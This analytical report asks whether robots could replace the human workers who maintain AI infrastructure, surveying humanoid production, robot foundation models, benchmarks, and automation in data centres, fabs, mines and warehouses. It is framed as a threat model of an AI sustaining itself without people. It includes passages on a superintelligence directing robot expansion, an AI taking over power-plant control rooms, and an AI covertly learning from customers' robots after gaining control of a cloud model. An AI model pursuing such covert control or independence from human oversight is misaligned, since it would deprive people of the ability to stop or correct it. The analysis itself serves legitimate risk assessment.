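The humanoid estimates are lower than the 10–30 million that the wartime cases suggested. They are also much lower than Benjamin Todd's estimate, in *Once robots can do physical jobs*, that converted car factories might make a billion robots a year in under five years. By weight, Todd's figure is not absurd, since carmakers produce roughly 90 million vehicles a year and the same mass of material would make nearly two billion robots of 70 kilograms. But a billion of Epoch's humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times what the world makes now, and spare capacity in car factories does little to supply them.

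Price would probably be less of an obstacle. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd starts from a cost of about $100,000 per robot when manufacturers make 10,000 humanoids a year, and suggests that each doubling of production might cut this by 20%. After ten doublings, when production reaches about 10 million a year, a robot would cost about $11,000.

Epoch estimates yearly production, and the number of robots in existence would be smaller at first. If output rose steadily from 200,000 a year to between 5 and 10 million over three years, factories would have built roughly 4.5 to 7.5 million humanoids. Delays in 2028 would make the total lower. If each robot replaced four workers, as Binder assumes, they could do the work of 18 to 30 million people. That is within Cotra's guess for how many people now sustain AI, but the robots would be enough only if they could do all of the jobs and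 nobody used them for anything else.

### Robots that build robots, and superintelligent managers

Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help build more robots and a superintelligence that directs the expansion, both of which would matter greatly after a fast takeoff. Including them would probably raise the estimates, though one would add much more than the other before 2031.

Robots would help little in the first year or two, because there would be few of them and assembly workers would not be scarce. They could do more by building factories around the clock and by staffing the plants that make reducers and machine tools. Denain and Rivière expect this to shorten the timetable after the first few waves of production. Robots might therefore raise output only modestly by the end of 2030, but growth in the following years could be much faster, since companies would no longer have to find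 and train people for each new plant.

Forethought expects a superintelligence to direct human workers before there are many robots, so it could raise robot production sooner. The size of the gain depends on what it speeds up. If it saved four months on the first factories and output then doubled every six months, production at any later date would be about 60% higher. If it doubled the growth rate for the whole three years, output would grow 2,500-fold instead of 50-fold, reaching 500 million robots a year instead of 10 million. The suppliers of every part would have to grow almost as fast. In *AI 2027*, the zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, their first year. The human managers in Epoch's analysis would need about three years and some luck to reach the same rate.

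A superintelligence might also avoid some of the limits by designing robots with fewer scarce reducers, or by putting arms on wheels where legs were unnecessary. It might then build fewer humanoids than Epoch has projected and still have more working machines. It would have less control over how quickly toolmakers could deliver the machines that cut precision gears.

An AI would also need the gear makers to cooperate. The main ones are in China and Japan, and people would still be running them when the expansion began. If either government became alarmed, it could stop shipments, and robot factories elsewhere would soon lack the gears that connect motors to joints.

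## Laboratory tests of what robots can do

Even with millions of robots, an AI would still depend on people if the robots couldn't replace a broken pump in a room they had never entered. Most laboratory tests so far involve towels and kitchen appliances, but they are still informative because chores in an unfamiliar home share some of the difficulties of repairs in an unfamiliar plant. In both settings, the objects vary and one mistake can spoil the whole job.

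### How a robot foundation model works

Older industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed for one job. A robot foundation model is a neural network that can do many jobs, often on several kinds of robot. It turns camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the sweet potato" into motor commands.

The paper *π0.7* (2026) describes a model by Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI for robots. The model receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, along with a few seconds of earlier frames and the positions of the robot's joints. Part of the network then computes the next 50 small movements, starting with random ones and correcting them in five rounds until they resemble what a skilled operator would do. On most of the company's robots, 50 movements take one second. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to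 a new set based on newer images, so it can adjust two or three times a second, for example when a towel slips.

Much of the training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot's arms while a computer records the images and movements. The model learns to predict what the person did next. Physical Intelligence adds videos of people doing tasks, material from the web, and recordings of earlier models' attempts, including failures. Copying failures would normally make a model worse, so the company labels recordings by speed, quality and mistakes. When the robot is working, the software gives the model the labels for a fast attempt of the highest quality with no mistakes. In a laundry test, adding poorer recordings improved a model trained with these labels but could harm one trained without them.

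Robots can also learn by trial and error. Physical Intelligence had previously let robots practise making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and trained separate models for these tasks by reinforcing what worked. π0.7, a single model, learned from recordings of that practice and performed about as well as the separate models.

Simulation works well for skills such as balance. In *Introducing Helix 02*, the Californian company Figure says it used only simulation to train the part of its model that keeps a humanoid upright. It ran more than 200,000 virtual environments at once and varied the conditions so that the result would work on real robots. Crumpled cloth and tangled cables are harder to simulate than a leg's contact with the floor.

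### Chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) argues that the biggest challenge in robotics is getting a robot to do even a simple task in a new place or with new objects, and that feats of agility are easier. In September 2026 Figure published a large test of this. It took humanoids running its Helix 2.5 model to 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that had supplied no training data, and the toys, towels and bedding were also new to the robots.

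To test how much a robot could learn from recordings of people, Figure trained two versions of the model on the same examples of each chore. One version had first learned from Index, Figure's collection of human behaviour. The Korean summary *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026) gives the counts.

| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
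| Tidying toys | All 13–15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows in place and duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The rules were fairly strict. If a person had to step in for safety, the attempt counted as a failure, and the robot had only a minute for each toy and three for each towel. But Figure chose the chores and trained a separate version of Helix 2.5 for each one. The robots did cope with new homes and objects, but the test gives no evidence that they could do a new chore. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry say the model doesn't generalise at all, which goes too far given how the robots handled new homes and objects. According to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026),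 Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

The robots were also slow at some tasks. In Figure's video, tidying a room took about a minute and a half, but folding four towels took more than five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). A robot that took five times as long as a person on each job would replace less than one worker, even if it ran day and night. Binder assumes that each robot replaces four.

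### New robots and new instructions

Physical Intelligence tested its π0.7 model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions, the model followed instructions considerably better than its predecessors. Its training recordings always showed rubbish going into the bin and dishes into a tub, but it could put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin when asked, which earlier models struggled to do. An AI that used such robots for repairs would often need them to do things that nobody had recorded.

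The company also had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, heavy industrial machines with simple two-fingered grippers, although it had recorded people folding laundry only with smaller, lighter arms. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice at steering robots, succeeded in 80.6% when they tried the job on the UR5e for the first time. Operators using the small arms often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but the model gripped from directly above on the UR5e, which suits the larger arms better. The operators were using clumsy equipment that they had not had time to get used to, and a person using bare hands would hardly ever fail to fold a shirt.

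New tasks with several stages were harder. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), an account for general readers, reports that the model made a few false starts and did not finish when simply told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used those spoken instructions to train another model to give them automatically, without recording any new robot movements. Success also depended heavily on the exact wording. A researcher quoted in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can…* said that half an hour spent improving the explanation raised the success rate in an early air-fryer experiment from 5% to 95%.

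The kitchen tasks took up to five minutes. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a form of memory that lets its models do tasks that take more than ten minutes. That is long enough to swap a part in a server, but many power station repairs take days.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind announced a model that can control a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The model also lets robots work as a team, though their dexterity still lags, according to *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026). In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) described a successor with better dexterity and reliability.

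Companies' results are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tasks and rules. Independent benchmarks are meant to solve this. In RoboArena, researchers at several universities run two models on the same task without knowing which is which, then record which did better. This ranks the models fairly, but even the best one may fail often. BEHAVIOR measures success directly, on long household chores in simulation. The winner of its 2025 contest earned about a quarter of the available credit. On another benchmark, MolmoSpaces, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 scores 20.5%, and a compressed version by Multiverse Computing scores 30.8%, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. These scores are far below the success rates companies report from their own tests. But π0.5 dates from April 2025, and a model trained mostly on images from real cameras may do worse in a simulated room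 than in a real one.

### Why 99% reliability is not enough

A long job usually requires every step to succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

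In Figure's toy test, the robot cleared all 14 toys in 40% of attempts, which suggests that it succeeded with about 94% of individual toys (0.94¹⁴ is roughly 0.4). Without Index it cleared the room in 5% of attempts, which implies about 81% per toy. These estimates assume that failures are independent, but some rooms were probably harder than others, so the real rates may differ. Still, a moderate improvement with each toy made the robot eight times as likely to finish the job. At 99% per toy, it would finish 87% of the time. Robots could therefore go fairly suddenly from failing at most long jobs to completing most of them, even if their basic skills improve only gradually.

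A single successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. In January 2026, Figure released a video of a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 separate actions over four minutes (Ngo, 2026, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*). The robot would need to succeed at each action about 99.8% of the time to complete the whole sequence nine times in ten.

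Robots can make up for many mistakes by trying again. If a robot notices each failure and gets a second attempt that is equally likely to succeed, its reliability on each step rises from 99% to 99.99%, and a 100-step job succeeds 99% of the time. In Figure's tidying video, the robot missed the last item, then approached it from another angle and picked it up. Some mistakes can't be fixed by a second attempt, such as dropping a silicon wafer, which ruins it. Robots at work still get help from people. A company that packs orders with Physical Intelligence's models said a newer version had made work less tiring for the remote staff who step in.

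An AI without human workers would have to repair the damage its own robots caused. Suppose a repair takes 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of breaking something that requires another repair of the same length. Each repair then leads to one more on average, so the backlog doesn't shrink. If the chance is 0.1%, 100 original faults lead to about 111 repairs in total. A small difference in reliability could therefore determine whether a plant kept running without people or slowly broke down.

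### Language models in charge of robots

A general language model could plan the work and tell a robot what to do. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how much Claude could help people use a robot. Eight researchers, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams and tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other team. Claude couldn't do the job alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

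Less than a year later, a newer model, Opus 4.7, did most of the work without help. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) compared its time with those of the two human teams on four tasks that both teams had finished, including connecting to the robot's camera and laser sensor. The team without Claude took 361 minutes, the team with Claude took 181, and Opus 4.7 averaged under ten over three trials. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands.

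Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball but controlled the pushes poorly. Controlling them well requires watching where the ball rolls and correcting the next push within moments. People could fetch the ball with a handheld controller after some practice, but the volunteers who tried to write a program to do it also failed. A researcher with more robotics experience succeeded, and Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models very likely could too, with more time and supporting software.

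Butter-Bench, an October 2025 test by the company Andon Labs, had similar results. Language models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner on office errands such as finding and delivering butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people averaged 95%. Claude improved so much between the two Fetch tests that newer models would probably score higher than 40%.

Neither experiment paired the language model with a model that was good at controlling movement. The air-fryer test suggests how such a pairing could work, with one model breaking the job into steps and another moving the arms. A superintelligence could probably plan very well, but it would still need a model that could control even simple movements, such as pushing a ball straight.

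### Microsoft's cable experiments

Few published tests involve the equipment that keeps an AI running. Microsoft's *CRAFT* describes a team that wants data centres to maintain themselves and has started with their networks. Starting there is sensible because network faults are a common cause of outages.

The robots handle optical transceivers, small plug-in units that connect fibre cables to switches by converting electrical signals to light and back. Plugging in a connector requires great precision. Microsoft's robot searches for the port partly by feel, measuring the force on the connector and adjusting its movements until the two line up. It has removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200, a type of AI server. Microsoft describes the robot's success rate as high but gives no figure.

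Dense cables also overlap and hide the ports, and a robot that grabbed one cable might pull on several others. Microsoft's solution is a chopstick-like tool that slides between the cables and pushes them aside. One UR5e arm uses the tool to make a gap, and another inserts the transceiver. The team tested this with randomly arranged cables, first in simulation and then on real equipment, and completed the whole sequence.

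A robot designed for cables can't fix a leaking coolant pipe, so a data centre that relied on such machines would need many kinds of them. But the chopstick is good evidence that a robot can do fiddly maintenance without a humanlike hand if engineers give it the right tool.

### Hands, data or control

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks touch is the main difficulty. In a 2025 essay he argued that humanoids won't learn to use their hands well by watching videos of people, because video doesn't record what the hand feels. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and someone with numb fingertips takes several times as long to light a match. When Brooks's essay came up in Cotra and Lee's debate, Collier mentioned the common reply that robots could combine simpler pressure sensors with other kinds of sensors, much as self-driving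 cars use laser and radar to make up for imperfect cameras.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the lack of training data matters more. He estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and no comparable collection of recorded movements exists for training robots.

Cotra and Binder think control matters most. Binder points out that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since performed surgery and built underwater structures by remote control. Some amputees farm and weld with a split hook, two rigid fingers worked by a cable. An AI with equally good control should also be able to do skilled work with such crude equipment.

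These examples are slightly weaker than they look. The wearer of a split hook usually has one healthy hand and can feel the cable pull. Many early manipulators linked the operator's hand mechanically to the gripper, so the operator could feel resistance too. Surgery is a better example, because for about two decades the most widely used surgical robots gave surgeons almost no sense of touch, and the surgeons learned to judge force by eye.

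The tests are mixed evidence for Brooks's view. π0.7 can peel vegetables and make espresso with simple grippers, guided by cameras and joint positions, which suggests that robots can do a lot of delicate work with little sense of touch. But Microsoft relied on force feedback to fit connectors into their ports, and Figure's newest robot has fingertip sensors and cameras in its palms. Touch probably matters most where parts fit tightly and the hand blocks the camera's view, which is often the case inside machinery.

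Control was clearly the problem in Project Fetch, since people could push the ball home with the same robot. In the shirt test, expert operators did no better than the model on a first attempt, so the arms may have limited both. But if the operators could reach 99% with a week's practice, control would be the main problem there too. The same comparison could help settle the dispute for repair work. If a skilled person steering a robot can repair a pump, the robot's body is good enough for the job and the AI needs better control, but if the person keeps failing after plenty of practice, the robot needs better hands.

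Figure's experiment is the strongest evidence for Goldberg's view, because the extra data was the only difference between the runs that scored 8% and 56%. Physical Intelligence likewise found that π0.7 was much worse at new tasks when trained without its most varied robot recordings.

The shortage of data might not last long, though. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company pays people for videos, and they upload 30 minutes of footage every second, or about 43,000 hours a day. At that rate, 100,000 years of video would take around 55 years to collect. Figure says it is on a path to collecting 100 times as much, which would cut this to less than seven months. However, the videos don't record forces or motor commands, so a robot probably learns less from an hour of them than from an hour of teleoperation. They may also lack examples of specialized maintenance, such as replacing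 the mirror in a lithography machine, even if they show thousands of people folding towels.

Developers currently use data to get better control, so the two explanations are largely compatible. Goldberg and Cotra differ more over whether a smarter AI would need so much data, which Cotra doubts. The rise from 5% to 95% in the air-fryer test gives her some support, because it required no new training data. The model already had the necessary skills and needed only a good explanation of how to combine them.

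Lee raises the problem of durability, which none of these tests measure. However skilled a humanoid is, it isn't economical if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week, while a human body can work for decades. He also thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, perhaps after someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. An AI that built new power stations could design them for its robots. But if it took over existing ones after people stopped working, its robots would have to use valves and panels made for human hands.

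### What a superintelligence could fix by thinking

A superintelligence could improve robots without any physical practice. It could find better instructions for them, which took people half an hour in the air-fryer test. It could write the software that connects them to their sensors, which Opus 4.7 did in minutes, and train their balance in simulation. It could also learn more from existing recordings, as Physical Intelligence did by labelling failures instead of discarding them. The shirt test suggests that it could redesign its robots without retraining them from scratch, since much of what a model learns on one pair of arms works on another.

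A superintelligence couldn't work out the stiffness of an old cable or the friction in a corroded valve without measuring them. Robots trained in a simulation with the wrong values would learn to do the wrong thing. Proving that a robot is reliable also takes many attempts. A robot that fails once in 1,000 attempts has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure, so an AI would need about 3,000 clean attempts to be reasonably confident of 99.9% reliability. At a minute per attempt, that would take one robot 50 hours, though 50 robots working at once could finish in an hour.

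Wear is harder to test quickly, because testing more robots at once doesn't shorten the time needed to see what five years of use does to a gearbox. Engineers speed up such tests with heavier loads and higher temperatures, but then have to estimate how the damage compares with normal use. An AI that needed its robots to last for decades might begin with a design that wore out sooner than expected, and would then have to produce spare parts faster.

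Learning a new task still takes practice. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the usual process, in which developers collect demonstrations, train a model, test it on the robot and use its failures to decide what to record next. Almond, a company that wants its two-armed robot to build itself, spent four days on this process before the robot could smooth the rough edges of spacers used in its own assembly. If an AI production stack involved 10,000 tasks of similar difficulty, one robot would take about 110 years to learn them, but 1,000 robots could divide the work and finish in 40 days. Tasks that robots can practise only on scarce equipment would take longer, because few owners would let a robot learn by trial and error on a working lithography machine, for example.

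An AI might not need robots of its own for this practice. Physical Intelligence's customers upload their robots' recordings to its servers. Most of the robots in its early tests, in countries including Japan and Switzerland, ran on models in the cloud, so the company can stop those robots by switching off the model. But an AI that gained control of the model could learn from every customer's robots at once, and the owners would notice only that their robots were improving.

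## Robots at work in data centres, chip plants and factories

Robots at work have to cope with whatever breaks, not just the chores their makers choose for them in laboratories, so their owners soon find out how often they need human help. In the industries that AI depends on, machines already carry silicon wafers, drive ore trucks and generate electricity with nobody on site, but people still do most of the repairs.

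### Meta's trials

In August 2026 WIRED reported that Meta was testing robots on work that data-centre technicians do by hand. The report, summarised in TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), drew on interviews with current and former workers. Two dual-armed robots from Watney Robotics have worked on network cables at Meta's campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Meta is also testing an arm from Kinova that restarts servers, and machines from ABB that reseat parts at its Prometheus data centre in Ohio. Reseating a part means pulling it out and pushing it back in, which often fixes a bad connection.

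More than a year into the trial, the Watney robots were still slower than technicians and worked under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't do the intensive cabling needed for Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are servers for advanced AI. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the company Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there had been many pilots and demos but "no provable working solution".

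Part of the difficulty is that the cables are packed so tightly. In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, He, Laufer and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to unplug a fibre-optic cable, clean its tip and plug it back in. Their best version succeeded in 76% of trials, but every other port on the board was empty. In a working rack, neighbouring cables can be less than a millimetre apart, and the two-fingered gripper wasn't dexterous enough to work among them.

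One Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping robot could take over up to 80% of the workload in some roles. The effect on a whole site would be smaller. If half of a campus's 200 staff had such roles, robots could do the work of up to 80 people, leaving at least 120 jobs, many of them looking after cooling and power.

TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports that Meta spokesman Francis Brennan told Ars Technica the country has a major shortage of skilled workers and that "we need more workers, not fewer". Brennan was talking about an infrastructure boom, and Meta's training programmes are for electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers. Meta could easily need more people to build data centres while employing fewer technicians in each one.

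The technicians' jobs may be changing even without robots. *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (Sheera, 2026) quotes a worker who complained that the company no longer wants people who can do complex troubleshooting and instead wants "smart hands" who are "just capable enough to follow AI instructions". This is one unhappy employee's view, but it describes an early form of the earpiece-guided work that Cotra and Lee discussed, which would make striking technicians easier to replace.

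### Microsoft's plan for data centres that repair themselves

Researchers at Microsoft, which built the chopstick-like cable tool, described four levels of automation in a November 2024 paper, according to Data Center Dynamics. At level 1, devices help technicians. At level 2, robots do specialised tasks under supervision, and at level 3 they do whole jobs with little supervision. At level 4 they do every repair, and nobody has to enter the halls. The researchers placed their own work between levels 2 and 3. Meta's cabling robots seem to be at level 2.

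One of Microsoft's prototype robots detaches a fibre cable from its transceiver, inspects both, cleans whatever is dirty and puts them back together. It can inspect eight fibre cores in less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. The whole job, which also uses a second robot to handle the transceiver, takes a few minutes.

Robots like these might reduce the number of repairs needed as well as doing them. Technicians sometimes cause a new fault by knocking a neighbouring cable during a repair. Partly for this reason, they rarely touch hardware until it fails. Microsoft's researchers think careful robots could service parts before they break. They also expect levels 3 and 4 to be easier to reach once robots reach level 2. That may be too optimistic, because the supervisor at level 2 handles the unusual cases, which are the hardest for robots.

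Better software can do some jobs that seem to need a person. In 2023, a dip in the power supply shut down cooling units at a Microsoft data centre in Sydney, and there weren't enough staff on site to restart them. The servers then shut down to avoid overheating. As Data Center Dynamics pointed out, Microsoft could have designed the system to restart the cooling units automatically. An AI that controlled a data centre's software could make many changes of this kind before it had any robots.

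Most robots that already work in data centres can't repair anything. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot, for example, patrols the site, records video and alerts people to problems. The company told Business Insider that data centres' interest in Spot had risen sharply over the past year (Fortune, 2026). Google and Amazon are also exploring data-centre robots, according to tbreak, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has advertised for an engineer to deploy robots that would help it build data centres faster.

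Construction robots are further along, at least for simple, repetitive work. At a Louisiana solar site that will help power Meta's Hyperion data centre, ten 72-ton machines together drive nearly 1,000 steel piles into the ground each day, according to *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026).

### What people still do in chip plants

Machines move nearly all the wafers in an advanced chip factory. Vehicles hanging from ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of up to 25 wafers between tools, and software routes each box. Small robots inside each tool load the wafers. People rarely touch a wafer, partly because skin and clothing shed particles that can ruin chips.

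Most of the remaining work is maintenance and adjustment. Technicians open the tools, clean them and replace worn parts, then run test wafers until the results return to normal. Engineers change the settings when results drift, and investigate when too many chips fail. This fits Lee's suspicion that fabs now employ people largely to deal with problems.

Toolmakers have begun to automate the maintenance as well. In December 2024 Lam Research, an American company that makes chipmaking tools, introduced a robot arm called Dextro. A technician moves it up to a tool and guides it through jobs such as tightening the bolts that seal a vacuum chamber. Lam said Dextro could install one kind of replacement part more than twice as accurately as a person. But Dextro was designed for a few models of etching tool, and a fab has many other kinds of tool. If each kind needed its own robot, those robots would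 need maintenance too.

Adjusting the settings is office work, so better AI could take it over sooner. In a 2023 experiment published in *Nature*, Lam's researchers had engineers and algorithms compete to develop an etching process on a simulated tool at the lowest cost. The engineers were better at finding roughly the right settings, and the algorithms were better at fine-tuning them. Having an engineer start and an algorithm finish cut the cost by about half. The algorithms had no knowledge of physics or chemistry, whereas today's AI models have a lot, so the engineers' advantage may already be much smaller.

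### Power stations, mines and factories with few people

Many hydroelectric stations and most wind and solar farms normally have nobody on site. Operators watch them from control rooms that may be hundreds of kilometres away, and crews drive out when something breaks. The United States has roughly 12,000 wind technicians for about 75,000 turbines, or about one for every six turbines. Plants that use fuel need more people. A large modern gas plant typically employs a few dozen, and an American nuclear plant employs several hundred.

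Control-room jobs would be the easiest for an AI to take over. An AI with access to the controls could respond to many of the alarms that would otherwise shut down an unattended coal plant, and the plant might then run until a conveyor jammed or a pipe leaked. This would give the AI more time after losing its human workers, but the AI would still need a person or robot to go to the plant and make repairs.

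Chinese orders for humanoid robots in 2025 were worth more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million), and state-owned companies placed many of them. According to Morgan Stanley figures in Fortune, these companies wanted the robots for entertainment or for places such as power plants and data centres. The robots ordered for power plants may not repair anything there, since they might only read gauges or greet visitors.

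Mining companies have automated much of their driving. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, with controllers in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. When the company planned Gudai-Darri, one of its most automated iron mines, it still expected the mine to have about 600 permanent jobs. People are needed to change truck tyres, repair crushers and do other work around the machines. Lee's example of a mine in Chile that needs a person on site is realistic, though a large mine today needs hundreds of people.

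Claims that a factory runs without workers often omit people who work there. *The New York Times* visited a Philips electric shaver factory in Drachten, in the Netherlands, in 2012 and reported several dozen workers on each shift, about a tenth as many as at a Philips plant in China. Accounts of the Drachten factory commonly mention 128 robots and only nine people.

### Amazon's million robots

Amazon has the best-known large fleet of working robots. When it deployed its millionth robot, it employed about 1.5 million people, 1.2 million of them in its warehouses, according to GeekWire. Most of the robots move shelves, pods or packages around buildings that Amazon designed for them, which is much easier than picking a single item out of a crowded bin.

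BTW Media describes a trial of Vulcan Pick, an Amazon robot that does this job. The robot succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts to extract an item, but it fulfilled only 4,690 (71.5%) of the 6,561 requests that Amazon's system assigned to it. The higher figure leaves out requests that the software put off because it couldn't plan a good way to reach the item. People can handle those requests in an Amazon warehouse, but an AI without people would have to find another way to fulfil them or leave them undone.

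The robots have also created work. As it installs more complicated equipment, Amazon says it expects to need up to three times as many maintenance technicians. Its planned $536 million robotic warehouse in Australia will have more than 1,000 human employees, according to *Inside Amazon's $536M Robotic Warehouse Where Humans Still Run the Show* (Ofonagoro, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2026).

### How many humanoids do useful work

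Few of the humanoids that companies ship do productive work. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotic-hand maker LinkerBot, told Bloomberg in October 2026 that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 and that the low thousands were actually working. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), which reports his estimate, adds that buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment. This is one businessman's guess, and his total is slightly higher than market researchers' counts.

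Helen Fang, an analyst at the bank HSBC, gives a more favourable picture for China in 2026, estimating that about half of demand comes from factories, 30% from government and private programmes, and 20% from exhibitions and demonstrations. Zhou and Fang may both be right, because a factory can buy a robot to train it or try it out. Counterpoint found that theme parks, shops and public venues, rather than factories, accounted for most of the increase in the third quarter, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

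Some factory robots are already very reliable at a single job. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour trial in which a robot called G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error, or one every 12.6 seconds. Given that many successes in a row, the robot's true failure rate is probably below about 0.13%. The robot also cut the time to handle a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9. But the parts in such a job arrive in much the same way every time, unlike the broken pumps that a robot maintaining infrastructure would have to handle.

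The clearest financial evidence comes from Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit. The company had to publish its accounts before it listed on the stock market in November 2026. It had sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, according to Nexithon Technologies. Three or four robots would bring in that much in six months at the $8,500 a month that Agility plans to charge for its next model.

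Agility says its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, about as many hours as 32 full-time employees work in a year. The most productive known site is a Georgia warehouse belonging to the logistics company GXO. Agility's humanoid robot, Digit, lifts plastic boxes off mobile robots there and puts them on conveyors, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Digit has moved more than 100,000 boxes at the site since 2024. A person moving one box every 30 seconds would need about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work, to do the same.

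Agility's slides list three robots at the GXO site. Neither company has published how many boxes a robot moves in an hour or how often a person has to help, so the total number of boxes moved is poor evidence of how independently the robots work. GXO is satisfied enough to be adding Agility's Digit robots at two more warehouses in 2027, but its chief executive says it hasn't yet made a return on its humanoids and expects to in a couple of years.

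Agility also has an order for 1,000 robots worth more than $300 million over three years. The order comes from a single customer with other ties to the company, and GeekWire reported that it depends on Agility reaching certain milestones. As of November, Agility had built only about ten of the new model, according to Nexithon Technologies.

*These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (Black, 2026) describes a mismatch between the $100,000 a year that each of these robots will earn and the $125,000 cost of materials for the previous model. The comparison is too harsh, because each robot would earn about $300,000 over the contract, though that money must also pay for assembly, repairs and software.

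The price would suit only some employers. At $102,000 a year, a robot that worked 2,000 hours would cost $51 an hour, more than most warehouse workers, but one that worked 8,000 hours would cost less than $13. Durability and charging time therefore matter almost as much as skill. Agility expects to have deployed about 7,000 of the new robots by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035. Even if its rivals deployed ten times as many, there would probably be far too few robots to replace the people who now sustain AI.

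### Starship and Waymo

Lee expects robots to spread slowly even after they work well. In his debate with Cotra, he gave the example of Starship, whose robots deliver meals along pavements. He saw them at George Mason University six years earlier and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since become far bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that it had to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that deliveries didn't earn much. He doesn't think it needed any major hardware breakthrough.

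Starship completed its millionth delivery in January 2021 and had passed nine million by October 2025, when it had about 2,700 robots in seven countries and planned to have more than 12,000 by 2027. That would be a fourfold increase in about two years, but 2,700 is a small fleet for a company founded in 2014.

Lee's other example is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. About ten years ago, he said, its software already handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Now that the software works, he expects Waymo to need years to build enough cars and get permission to use them.

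Waymo's recent growth supports his argument less. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. It was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and more than 400,000 by February 2026, doubling about every seven months. For comparison, Uber arranged about 38 million trips a day in late 2025, including food deliveries. If Waymo kept doubling its rides every seven months, it would reach that number in about five and a half years. Both parts of Lee's description are right, but the slowest stage came before the software was good enough.

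Waymo also still needs people. In early 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. In Atlanta it was paying delivery drivers to close car doors that passengers had left open, because an open door stops the car from leaving.

Waymo's self-driving cars can suddenly need more human help. When a power cut switched off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of the cars stopped in the road. They could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for confirmation to a remote assistant, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. A robot fleet that rarely needs human help may need a lot of it in an emergency, and the sudden loss of all human workers would be an emergency for every fleet at once.

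### The incentive to automate AI's own supply chain

Companies have more reason to automate data centres and fabs than lunch deliveries. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* says that a data-centre repair can take many hours or even days. If an hour of GPU use is worth $2, leaving an eight-GPU server idle for a day until a technician arrives costs $384, whereas a delivery robot earns a few dollars per trip. Cotra argues that the gain in chipmaking would come from building more fabs, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make.

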